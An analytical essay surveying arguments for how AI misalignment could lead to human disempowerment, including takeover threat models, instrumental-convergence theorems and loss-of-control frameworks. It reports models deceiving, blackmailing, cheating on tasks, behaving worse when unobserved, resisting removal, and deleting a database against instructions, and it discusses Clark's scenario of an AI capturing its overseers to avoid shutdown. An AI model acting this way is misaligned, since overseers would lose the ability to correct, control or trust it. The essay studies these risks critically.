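# How arguments from AI misalignment in general reach human disempowerment

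## How recent risk frameworks move from misalignment to catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ, to any degree, from what its developers or users intended. Some researchers fear that misaligned systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. Much of this concern is about disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control over its own future.

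The best-known argument for the danger depends on the power-seeking premise, which is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Power here means whatever helps an agent achieve a wide range of goals, such as money, computing resources, influence or weapons. This is the narrow argument. A widened argument starts from misalignment in general and does not require the power-seeking premise. Either way, the argument has to make the step from "some powerful systems are misaligned" to "humanity is disempowered".

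The power-seeking premise makes that step easier to explain. A system that seeks power over people has a reason to act against them, to keep going, and to resist anyone who tries to correct it. Many such systems would all gain at human expense, whatever their other differences. Without the premise, an argument has four questions to answer separately: why a system's faults would harm people, why the harm would grow so large, why nobody would correct it, and why the faults of many systems would add up instead of cancelling out. Frameworks published since 2023 answer only some of these questions.

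### DeepMind's review of threat models

In 2022, most researchers who wrote about the danger still based their arguments on power-seeking. That November, Zac Kenton and seven colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published "Clarifying AI X-risk" (existential risk), a short survey of published accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. The survey classified each account by the technical fault at its start and by the path from that fault to the catastrophe. Vika (2022) collected it with the team's other posts on the subject in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*.

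Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are two technical faults that count as misalignment. In specification gaming, developers reward something that only approximates what they want, and the system learns to deliver the approximation. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be fine, but the system learns the wrong goal from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of each. Feedback on answers made some systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. And an agent that had learned to collect a coin, always in the same spot, still went to that spot after researchers moved the coin, and ignored the coin itself. The coin agent put nobody in danger, and faults like these do not in themselves amount to catastrophe, so an argument that misalignment leads to catastrophe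 has to explain how.

The DeepMind group found that most paths to catastrophe involved power-seeking. Their companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, puts accounts by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah in that category. In a smaller set of accounts, catastrophe comes from the interaction of many systems. Carlsmith makes the step to disempowerment an explicit premise, that systems seeking power in unintended ways will together gain so much that practically all humans permanently lose theirs. In Cotra's scenario, correction fails because the model behaves well while humans are in control, then defends itself against their attempts to regain control once it slips. Christiano describes a failure across many systems, in which one influence-seeking system does something catastrophic during a period of strain, conditions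 change for all the others, and they fail in a cascade.

The reviewers were sympathetic to these accounts but found gaps in them. They wrote that Christiano does not specify which systems people would have automated, so nobody can judge how likely the cascade is, and they asked why governments wouldn't keep military decisions in human hands. They also thought Carlsmith had said too little about whether advanced systems would seek power by default. Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises, which run from powerful planning systems becoming feasible to humanity's loss of power being an existential catastrophe. He multiplied their probabilities to reach a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios that break his assumptions. The later arguments mostly describe scenarios of that kind.

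### Amodei's "more moderate and more robust version"

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, treats AI as dangerous without relying on the power-seeking premise. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He worries about what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work unaided for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks readers to picture a country of 50 million such geniuses, and he thinks it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. He therefore assumes near the start that AI is capable of harm on that scale, and his argument is about whether it would choose to cause it.

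He rejects two answers. One is that models do what developers train them to do, and so could never become dangerous unprompted, a view he attributes to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. He responds by listing things models have already done, including deception, blackmail, sycophancy and cheating on software tasks. The other answer is that power-seeking is inevitable because developers train a model on many tasks and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. On this view, the model learns to seek power in training and then does so in the world, at people's expense.

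Amodei objects that this is a loose argument about incentives that its supporters treat as a proof, and that in his experience simple accounts of what a model will learn often turn out wrong. He also objects that it assumes a model that pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else from there. He reports that Anthropic's researchers find instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or personas, from the human writing they learn from first. Later training mostly selects among these personas, and can also teach a model how to go about a task. This matters for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means, such as power, useful, because a model that has learned its methods directly does not have to derive them from its goal.

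This evidence is about the models of early 2026, though, and Amodei expects coherence to increase as models take on longer tasks. He also takes little comfort from the evidence. He adds in a footnote that the simple story rests on other hidden assumptions, which should make people less worried about that story and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

What he puts in its place runs roughly as follows:

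1. Training produces many undesired or strange behaviours, for many different reasons, and developers predict them badly.
2. Some fraction of these are coherent, focused and persistent.
3. Some fraction are destructive or threatening, at first to individual people and on a small scale.
4. As models become more capable, the threat extends, "perhaps eventually to humanity as a whole".

In the last line, Amodei moves from misalignment to catastrophe, qualifying the claim with "perhaps". His argument concerns only behaviours that are both coherent and destructive, and he doesn't estimate how common these are. He seems to think training produces so many odd behaviours that at least one is likely to be both. He says explicitly that he doesn't need a specific story of how disaster would happen or a claim that it will. In his view, the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability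 is enough for existential danger.

The argument about coherence is weaker than it looks because it assumes that at least some unwanted traits, such as a paranoid streak or a bad idea absorbed from a novel, become as persistent as a model's pursuit of its task. Models become more coherent because developers train them to finish long tasks. It doesn't follow that this training makes unwanted traits equally persistent.

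His examples are stranger than those in the older literature. A model might have read so much science fiction about AI rebellion that it expects itself to rebel. It might push a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve extermination for eating animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game and must eliminate all the other players to win. Or training might give it a personality that would be called psychotic, paranoid or violent in a human. "None of these are power-seeking, exactly", he writes; they are weird psychological states that involve coherent, destructive behaviour. He adds that power-seeking could also emerge as a personality trait rather than from calculation.

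Each of these examples already contains the harm to people. Nobody has to explain why a model bent on extermination is bad for humans, as they would for a model that is lazy or flatters its users, two other faults on Amodei's list. But this also makes the examples a thin slice of the class he began with. Misalignment in general covers the laziness and the flattery, and the catastrophe comes from the few cases where the fault happens to be murderous. (Whether even a murderous system could finish the job without first gathering power is a separate dispute.)

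Amodei says more about why nobody would catch the fault in time. A model can behave one way in testing and another in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment evaluations as tests, and when the company's interpretability team altered a test model's internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse. He expects hidden faults to be most likely when systems go from weaker than humans to stronger, because the range of things they could do, including hiding their actions, widens so much then. Developers can fix any one fault they know about, but he fears that there are a vast number and that some will be discovered only when it is too late.

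In one of Amodei's own examples, Anthropic found a fault and fixed it. The company had told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a bad person, and went on to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instruction to invite Claude to cheat, on the grounds that this would help staff understand the environments. It found this fault in an experiment, with full control over the model. Amodei worries about faults that nobody finds, but he gives no particular reason to expect that a missed fault would lead a model to exterminate humanity.

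Another objection is that many AI systems would keep each other in check, as people do. Amodei answers that humans vary enormously, whereas AI companies share many training and alignment techniques, which could fail everywhere in the same way. He adds that training costs so much that all systems might descend from very few base models. And where attack is easier than defence, a small misaligned minority could do great harm no matter how many well-behaved systems opposed it.

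The reply about shared training is most convincing for copies of a single model, which share flaws because they are the same program. It is less convincing across companies, because his examples are odd, accidental faults, and the odder and more accidental a fault is, the less reason there is to expect a rival's model to have it too. Even systems that share a fault might not act together, since a million paranoid systems might be as suspicious of one another as of people. The point about attack and defence avoids these problems because it doesn't require the faults of many systems to combine. It depends instead on how much the available weapons favour attack over defence, and on whether a misaligned system could get hold of them.

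Amodei claims no more than this argument supports. He denies that "AI misalignment (and thus existential risk from AI)" is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He still considers the risk real enough to justify significant costs to his own company. People more worried than he is have complained that he concedes too much. In the quoted phrase, he moves from misalignment to existential risk with a single word, "thus", inside a parenthesis.

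### Loss of control in official and industry texts

Governments and companies mostly write about "loss of control", which usually means something less than disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, has a section on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a research agenda that more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries helped to write. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, lists it among the risks that developers must assess and mitigate. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss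 of Control Risk* both sort it into degrees.

| Text | What counts | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues | One or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or not at all |
| Singapore Consensus 2026, Bengio and colleagues | Advanced systems operate outside human control | No clear path |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not specified |
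| "Bounded" loss of control, Stix and colleagues | Great damage or suffering that is hard to contain | Yes, perhaps at great cost |
| "Strict" loss of control, Stix and colleagues | Maximal and permanent damage, such as extinction | No |
| Level 5, Institute for Security and Technology | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale | Corrective measures fail; few options for containment |

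Stix and colleagues compared existing definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether the system must be more intelligent than humans or only sufficiently capable, whether humans lose control or oversight, and whether the loss has to be irreversible. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". The criticism has some merit, since a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has literally escaped control.

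Two of the definitions became broader in 2026. The Singapore text dropped artificial general intelligence as its example of the kind of system involved. The 2025 Safety Report required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it uncertain whether a case with a very costly recovery would qualify. The 2026 report counts such a case as loss of control, although it would not be disempowerment, which is permanent.

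In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems are misaligned. For it to happen, a system must have the capability to undermine control and a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. That propensity can come from misalignment or from a person who tells the system to undermine control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of control. The scale of the harm depends largely on how critical the surrounding systems are and what access and permissions people have granted the AI. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

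Bengio and colleagues write that a misaligned system might conceal its actions or resist shutdown so that it can keep pursuing its goal. This brings back a small part of instrumental convergence without using the term. The definition of loss of control excludes any episode that people could easily end, but that gives no reason to expect correction to fail. The Safety Report says almost nothing about how the faults of several systems might combine, and it does not claim that disempowerment will follow. It notes that some experts find human extinction plausible and others do not. In February 2026 it judged that the evidence could not show whether existing capabilities and propensities would grow into a loss of control.

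The definition of loss of control in the EU's Code does not require human disempowerment. Read literally, it covers incidents that have already happened, and Stix and colleagues give two examples: a coding system that wiped a production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the EU market. Even on this stricter reading, the definition requires market-wide damage, not a threat to humanity's future. Company policies address an even earlier step. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, have committed to testing their models for one precondition of losing control, namely capabilities that would help a system undermine it.

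The Safety Report's section on loss of control sets aside the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, includes this alongside active undermining of control. It adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that AI systems might slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This last route partly explains how many systems could together cause loss of control, since influence can accumulate across a whole economy without any single system doing anything dramatic. It does not explain why people who saw this happening would fail to reverse it, and the Consensus, which is a research agenda, presents the matter as a topic for study. The Institute for Security and Technology also expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once.

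*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) further loosens the conditions for catastrophe, arguing that enough disruption could make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. If that is right, a catastrophe need not leave an AI in charge, and searching for a system with ambitions is the wrong way to identify the danger. But disruptions tend to pass, so this argument needs an especially good explanation of why the loss would be permanent.

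### Where disempowerment falls on a graded scale

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for concrete scenarios of loss of control. They found 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and could estimate the economic cost of 12. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The other eight, which included infrastructure failures, engineered pandemics and a large war, make up the "Bounded" category. This category starts at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. The researchers call anything smaller "Deviation" and do not treat it as loss of control.

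Stix and colleagues treat disempowerment as out of scope because of its uncertain nature, but their method would have measured it poorly anyway. They plot each scenario by how severe it is and how hard it is to interrupt, but they use the same estimate of economic damage for both, so no scenario on their graph can be permanent without also being economically ruinous. If people lived comfortably but could never again decide anything important, their loss of power would be total even though the economic damage might be zero.

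Stix and colleagues make a broader argument that starts from people's decisions more than from any system's. Commercial and strategic pressure leads people to put capable systems into high-stakes settings with ever broader access and permissions. Eventually some systems have, or could acquire, everything they would need to cause a loss of control, which Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability". After that, a catalyst is enough to cause one. Because the catalyst can be a malfunction that involves no misalignment, solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think it highly likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point, and they want governments and developers to keep the state of vulnerability from turning into an actual loss of control indefinitely, through restricted permissions, testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

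In this account, humans hand power to AI systems, so no system has to seek it. This explains the size of the harm without assuming a "country of geniuses", but it explains less well why the harm would be permanent. The threat that Stix and colleagues expect society to face may be Bounded or Strict, and two-thirds of the scenarios whose costs they could estimate were Bounded. In one of these, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline and the AI resists removal, but they slowly recover.

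## The objection that misalignment in general is too weak

Amodei and the official frameworks start from misalignment of any kind, which includes many mild faults. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that only extreme misalignment would lead a system to disempower humanity, and that the leading arguments give no good reason to expect misalignment that extreme. He directs this objection at the narrow argument, but it applies at least as well to the widened one, which omits the premise that was supposed to explain why a modest fault would be dangerous.

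### From useful power to world domination

Many statements of instrumental convergence follow one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2012. Thorstad thinks it runs two claims together, and that the narrow argument needs a third:

1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
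3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

He disputes the inference from Goal Realization, not Goal Realization itself. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent has many goals at once, so it won't necessarily take an action that would serve one of them.

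Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Most people pursue some money and influence, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone sets out to control all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because the chances of success are poor, but also because most people don't find world domination appealing. Since the narrow argument ends with humanity disempowered, it has to show that AI systems would want power on that scale, even if getting it meant disempowering humanity.

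Thorstad may demand too much of the argument here. Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough to disempower humanity. A risk can be serious without being likely. But anyone who defends this weaker claim still has to explain why the chance isn't negligible, and that requires some account of how a system would come to seek so much power.

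### How strong the fault has to be

The usual account, which Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, that misaligned agents would be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and that many agents would therefore be likely to do so. Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, because its goal would be undesirable. People may well deploy systems like that, but it would be very surprising if those systems overthrew humanity to get people to drink more green tea.

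The argument works only if misalignment means something much stronger, and Thorstad suggests two possibilities. One is catastrophic underweighting, in which a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. The other is rapid swamping, in which a system values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. Such a system could regard disempowerment as terrible and still choose it if it expected to achieve enough of the other goal.

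Rapid swamping makes the green tea example less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a system scores the loss of human control at minus 1,000 and each extra cup of tea at plus one millionth. Over a few thousand cups the fault is invisible, but beyond a billion cups the tea outweighs the loss of control. People can drink tea without being in charge, so losing control wouldn't rule out those cups. If the value of tea instead levels off at a total of 10, no amount of tea can outweigh the loss. The size of a fault in everyday use is therefore a poor guide to its strength. It matters more whether the value keeps adding up, and whether the system could ever bring about enough of it to outweigh the loss of control.

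Thorstad would presumably reply that someone has to show that training produces values like these. He considers the two usual explanations of how training goes wrong and thinks neither shows this. The first is a badly specified reward. One agent that lost points for visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a much larger failure of this kind, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials.

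Thorstad accepts that this could happen if developers had to write a system's goals as a simple formula, but he sees no reason to assume a superintelligence would need its instructions in that form. Language models already have a good grasp of morality and what people mean, and he thinks this makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

The second explanation is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, which had learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, cut down whole forests where trees were scarcer. Thorstad thinks such errors become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He adds that no known case is nearly as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

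He is probably right about keys and chests. But training can cover a great deal of human knowledge and still leave out the situation that matters most, a real opportunity to take over. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the problem as making sure a system's motives carry over safely the first time safety really depends on them. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful, because current models already behave well in many situations unlike their training. But a system's record on ordinary tasks is only indirect evidence about what it would do if nobody could stop it.

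### What GPT-4o's answers show

Thorstad also relies on a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm. It also rejected a plan to collect keys without opening any chests.

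These answers are evidence against one version of the worry, in which a system does something terrible because it misunderstands the request. GPT-4o plainly understood that people who want a cure for cancer don't want tumours. But its answers are much weaker evidence about what a system would do with laboratories and a budget. The model was describing what an imaginary computer would do, and developers train such models to give answers that people approve of. Russell published his tumour example in 2019, so the model's training data may well have included it, along with the expected reaction.

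Thorstad himself raises the most damaging point, which is that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans. We should therefore expect reassuring answers from both safe and scheming systems. GPT-4o was presumably too weak to scheme on any scale, which makes its answers more believable but also less relevant, because the argument is about much more capable systems.

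Still, GPT-4o's answers should count as some evidence. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment tend to treat bad behaviour as evidence but give good behaviour no weight. He thinks that models learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, from their training text, and that this makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' later goals. He also points out that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it understood the concepts.

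### Reasons to put the power-seeking premise back

One response to Thorstad is that the widened argument should have kept the power-seeking premise. Perhaps even an ordinary fault, without extreme values, can give a system a reason to take over, because power is useful.

The philosopher Leonard Dung made a case of this kind in 2024, as part of an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that a misaligned system would try to disempower humanity if it were able to succeed. A system that optimises for a goal will use any means that it believes to be achievable, helpful and without too many drawbacks. Disempowering humanity would stop people from interfering and free up enormous resources, and a sufficiently superior system could do it with little effort. Dung's example is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, but he says that the same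 reasoning applies to virtually every other misaligned goal.

If that were right, it would establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for nearly all misaligned systems that are strong enough. But Dung measures the drawbacks by the system's own goals, and a system that cares about people would count their disempowerment as a large drawback in itself. He discusses a similar objection, that power is useful to humans too, yet most don't try to subjugate everyone else. He answers that people who would refrain have the wellbeing of others among their final goals, and so are in effect aligned with humanity. The green-tea system could also have that goal and still be misaligned by Dung's definition, since one of its goals isn't what its designers wanted. His answer therefore supports Thorstad's point that the weight a system gives to people is what matters, and that we can infer little about this weight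 from misalignment alone.

In the later paper *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) assume an AI that surpasses humans in practically every kind of thinking and could dominate humanity. They defend the claim that such an AI would be likely to dominate humanity if misaligned. They claim only that their argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

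The philosopher Nate Sharadin objects that an extreme amount of power is generally no better for achieving a goal than a moderate amount, which is close to Thorstad's point about degree. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. Having fun tonight takes very little power, but more power would always help with maximising pleasure, which has no limit in space or time. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such open-ended goals. They add that a system might seek power even if it had a better way to pursue its goal, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

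Rapid swamping needs an open-ended goal, since such a goal lets small gains add up without limit. So this reply bears directly on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and it is better than a general appeal to the usefulness of power. It still doesn't show that the gains would outweigh whatever importance the system attached to human control. The commercial premise is doubtful too. Carlsmith sees no strong argument that systems with unlimited time horizons would be useful to businesses, and notes that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to seize more computing power. But he thinks that some jobs, such as helping a company to grow over five years, need fairly long horizons, and that a system could acquire an unlimited one by accident.

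Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider the objection that an advanced system might not be a coherent maximiser. Its behaviour might instead come from many competing habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. They answer that the kind of system they have in mind would be able to plan, and would then notice how useful power is. Even without planning, they argue, training selects habits that work, and grabbing power often works. They add that many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, which is nearly the opposite of what Thorstad thinks about most people. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has ever had that option.

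They end by conceding that a system might be misaligned and still pose a comparatively low risk of takeover if it runs on habits or its goals have natural limits. In effect, they accept Thorstad's objection for a large part of what "misalignment" covers.

### When taking over is easy

Carlsmith, whose premises Thorstad is criticising, has since written that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now says that the whole balance of a system's options has to favour power, and that it isn't enough for some part of its motives to do so. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught, and on how content she is with her job.

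This separates the considerations in Thorstad's bank robbery example and shows how opportunity can explain some of what he attributes to values. If the theft were certain to succeed, fear of failure wouldn't deter her. If there were many ways to do it, she could probably find one she didn't mind too much. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument tacitly assumes a superintelligence in this position, able to take over the world very easily and by many different paths. Such a system would take over if it saw some benefit in doing so compared with its best alternative, even if it didn't crave power.

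The easy-takeover reply comes closest of the replies to meeting Thorstad's demand, because if takeover is easy, a mild preference could produce an extreme result. A system that objected to a particular method, such as lying, might still find another way to take over. But any takeover means that people lose control, so a system that objected to that could not get around its objection by choosing a different method. The reply therefore still depends on the system giving little weight to human control or caring even more about something else.

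Carlsmith doesn't think any of this is inevitable. He expects future systems to plan and to care about outcomes in the world, but is much less sure that their incentives would favour going rogue. He also thinks people may well be able to avoid giving any single system such an advantage.

### One goal or a hundred

Amodei objected that the narrow argument assumes a system with a single narrow goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that this misunderstands the example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips. Theorists use one goal because it makes the mechanics easier to explain. He said a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce exactly the same results.

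In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this reply and takes it further. He argues that power helps with any goal it does not directly contradict, and that for a sufficiently advanced system, a complicated set of goals is equivalent to a single one. Power is especially useful, he adds, to a system that is still unsure of its ultimate goals. He thinks the argument also applies to systems that don't reason purely about consequences, since a system that cared about virtue or followed rules would also conclude that it was good to grow more powerful. He treats the psychological complexity that Amodei sees in current models as a way of coping with their limitations, and expects it to disappear as those limitations do.

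This is partly right. Suppose each of the hundred goals is for a different object, and the value the system places on having more of an object declines at a different rate for each. With modest resources, the system would make some of everything, but with vast resources it would make enough of most objects and spend nearly all the rest on the one whose value declined most slowly. It would then look almost as single-minded as the paperclip maximiser, so having many goals is no protection in itself.

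Having a hundred goals isn't dangerous in itself either. If one of them were that people should stay in control, and it carried enough weight, the result would be quite different. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. He says his argument depends on none of the hundred goals being a future full of happy beings who care about one another. As he says, the number of goals is irrelevant, and the dispute is about which goals the AI has.

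Mowshowitz's argument has the same gap, because he makes an exception for goals that power directly contradicts, and power over humanity contradicts the goal of leaving humans in charge. His claim about virtue supports Goal Pursuit at best. A decent person may well want more influence to do more good and still be horrified at the thought of ruling everyone permanently. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would follow only if sufficiently advanced systems lost that horror along with their other complications. Mowshowitz's evidence is that humans behave more optimally as they master a particular field, but a chess player can learn to stop making sentimental moves and still care about the opponent's welfare.

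### Counting possible goals

If the dispute is about which goals a system will have, one way to settle it is to count possible goals rather than predict the system's actual ones. Several of the arguments for expecting power-seeking include the claim that most possible goals favour it, or that hardly any possible goals are good for people.

The best-known formal version is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which Thorstad examines at length. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They then reassign the rewards among the states and ask which moves are best. If one move leads to equivalents of all the options that another offers, and to others as well, at least as many reassignments favour the move with more options as favour the other. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state,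 so most reassignments make it better to stay switched on.

Thorstad objects to using this theorem as an argument for catastrophe. First, an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anybody, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at others' expense. Second, we could replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would go there and stay, which would easily solve the problem. A defender could reply that no sensible agent would go there, since the sheep-counting states are all much alike, but they would then be admitting that the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

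His remaining objection applies well beyond this theorem. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. Swapping the numbers gives a set of values on which he would rob her, but he was never likely to have those values. He could also have blackmailed or murdered her, and each extra crime increases the number of possible sets of values that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how a particular agent came by its values, which a count of possible values doesn't include.

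Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a more general version of the counting argument. He imagines an agent with randomly generated goals. It is certain to care about something, could have any pattern of preferences, and is as likely to prefer any one outcome as any other. He treats power as the range of lotteries available to the agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. With some idealisation, staying alive, gaining information and acquiring resources all widen the range.

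Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His proof compares two options, which can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives each of the others a one-third chance. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's chance to a half and gives each of the others a one-sixth chance.

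| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No way of ranking the two options by power would predict both choices. Tarsney concludes that in a world like ours, where power is risky to pursue and nobody can hope to have all of it, we may be able to predict rather little about what AI systems will do from the fact that power is useful.

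He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value could prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future systems have a good chance of getting it, most of them would be tempted to try, unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a lot by trying.

That is power on the scale of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so Tarsney does more than most to bridge the gap that Thorstad points out. But he does it for agents with random goals, which give no special importance to whether humans remain in control, so the set-up already assumes that the agents underweight human control. He says that he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and that they might be compatible with human interests. A system might also have an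 aversion to seeking power for its own sake. And one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. For example, if a group of very deferential friends order a pizza, and everyone would go along with whatever anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

Tarsney is surely right that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But his theorems don't show that the chance is 50%, since that would depend on how training distributes goals.

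Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung offer an argument that is meant to work even if instrumental convergence is false. They ask readers to imagine that superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave or annihilate humanity are on their way to Earth, and that nobody can predict what they want. Most people would find this alarming. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that people need very specific conditions to flourish, so most goals a powerful system could have would be bad for them. The analogy is a good reason not to build such a system without knowing what it would want. But as an argument that disempowerment is likely, it again relies on how many possible goals would be bad for people, and Thorstad can again ask how many of those goals training would produce, especially since AI systems, unlike the aliens, are trained on human writing.

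Yudkowsky anticipated this answer. He wrote that monkeys typing with the letter patterns of English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but that the chance would still be effectively zero. Similarly, training on human text could make human values much more likely in an AI without making them likely. This is a fair warning against treating any improvement as enough, but the analogy holds only if a safe system has to get something as intricate as a Shakespeare play right. Carlsmith grants that slightly wrong values could be ruinous if a superintelligence pursued them over the long term as hard as possible. But he thinks developers should aim for something easier, a system that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue. He thinks such a system could be safe even if its motives were quite strange. He concedes that it might find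 some way of taking over that its scruples didn't cover. Even so, developers would have to get much less right to make an AI refuse to take over than to give it the whole of human values.

### Caring about people without leaving them in charge

Anyone with ordinary morals would refuse to rob a bank or give people tumours, but disempowerment might not look so clearly wrong. Aaron Kingsley Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a system whose goal is human welfare, correctly specified. The system has no reason to kill anyone. But as long as people can override it, they might stop it before it has done all the good it could, and a system that is certain of its goal will count that as a loss. It could make an override less likely without hurting anybody, perhaps by making itself indispensable or by influencing the people who hold the override. Humans would then keep their formal authority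 but never be in a position to use it.

The few people with a veto are only a small part of the population whose welfare the system is adding up. Suppose that a thousand overseers can stop a system that serves a billion people. Even if capturing the overseers made their lives worthless, it would reduce total welfare by only a millionth, and the system would come out ahead if a freer hand let it raise welfare by more than that. (Clark gives the relationship as a formula and declines to put numbers in it, because the likely ranges are the least defensible part of his argument.)

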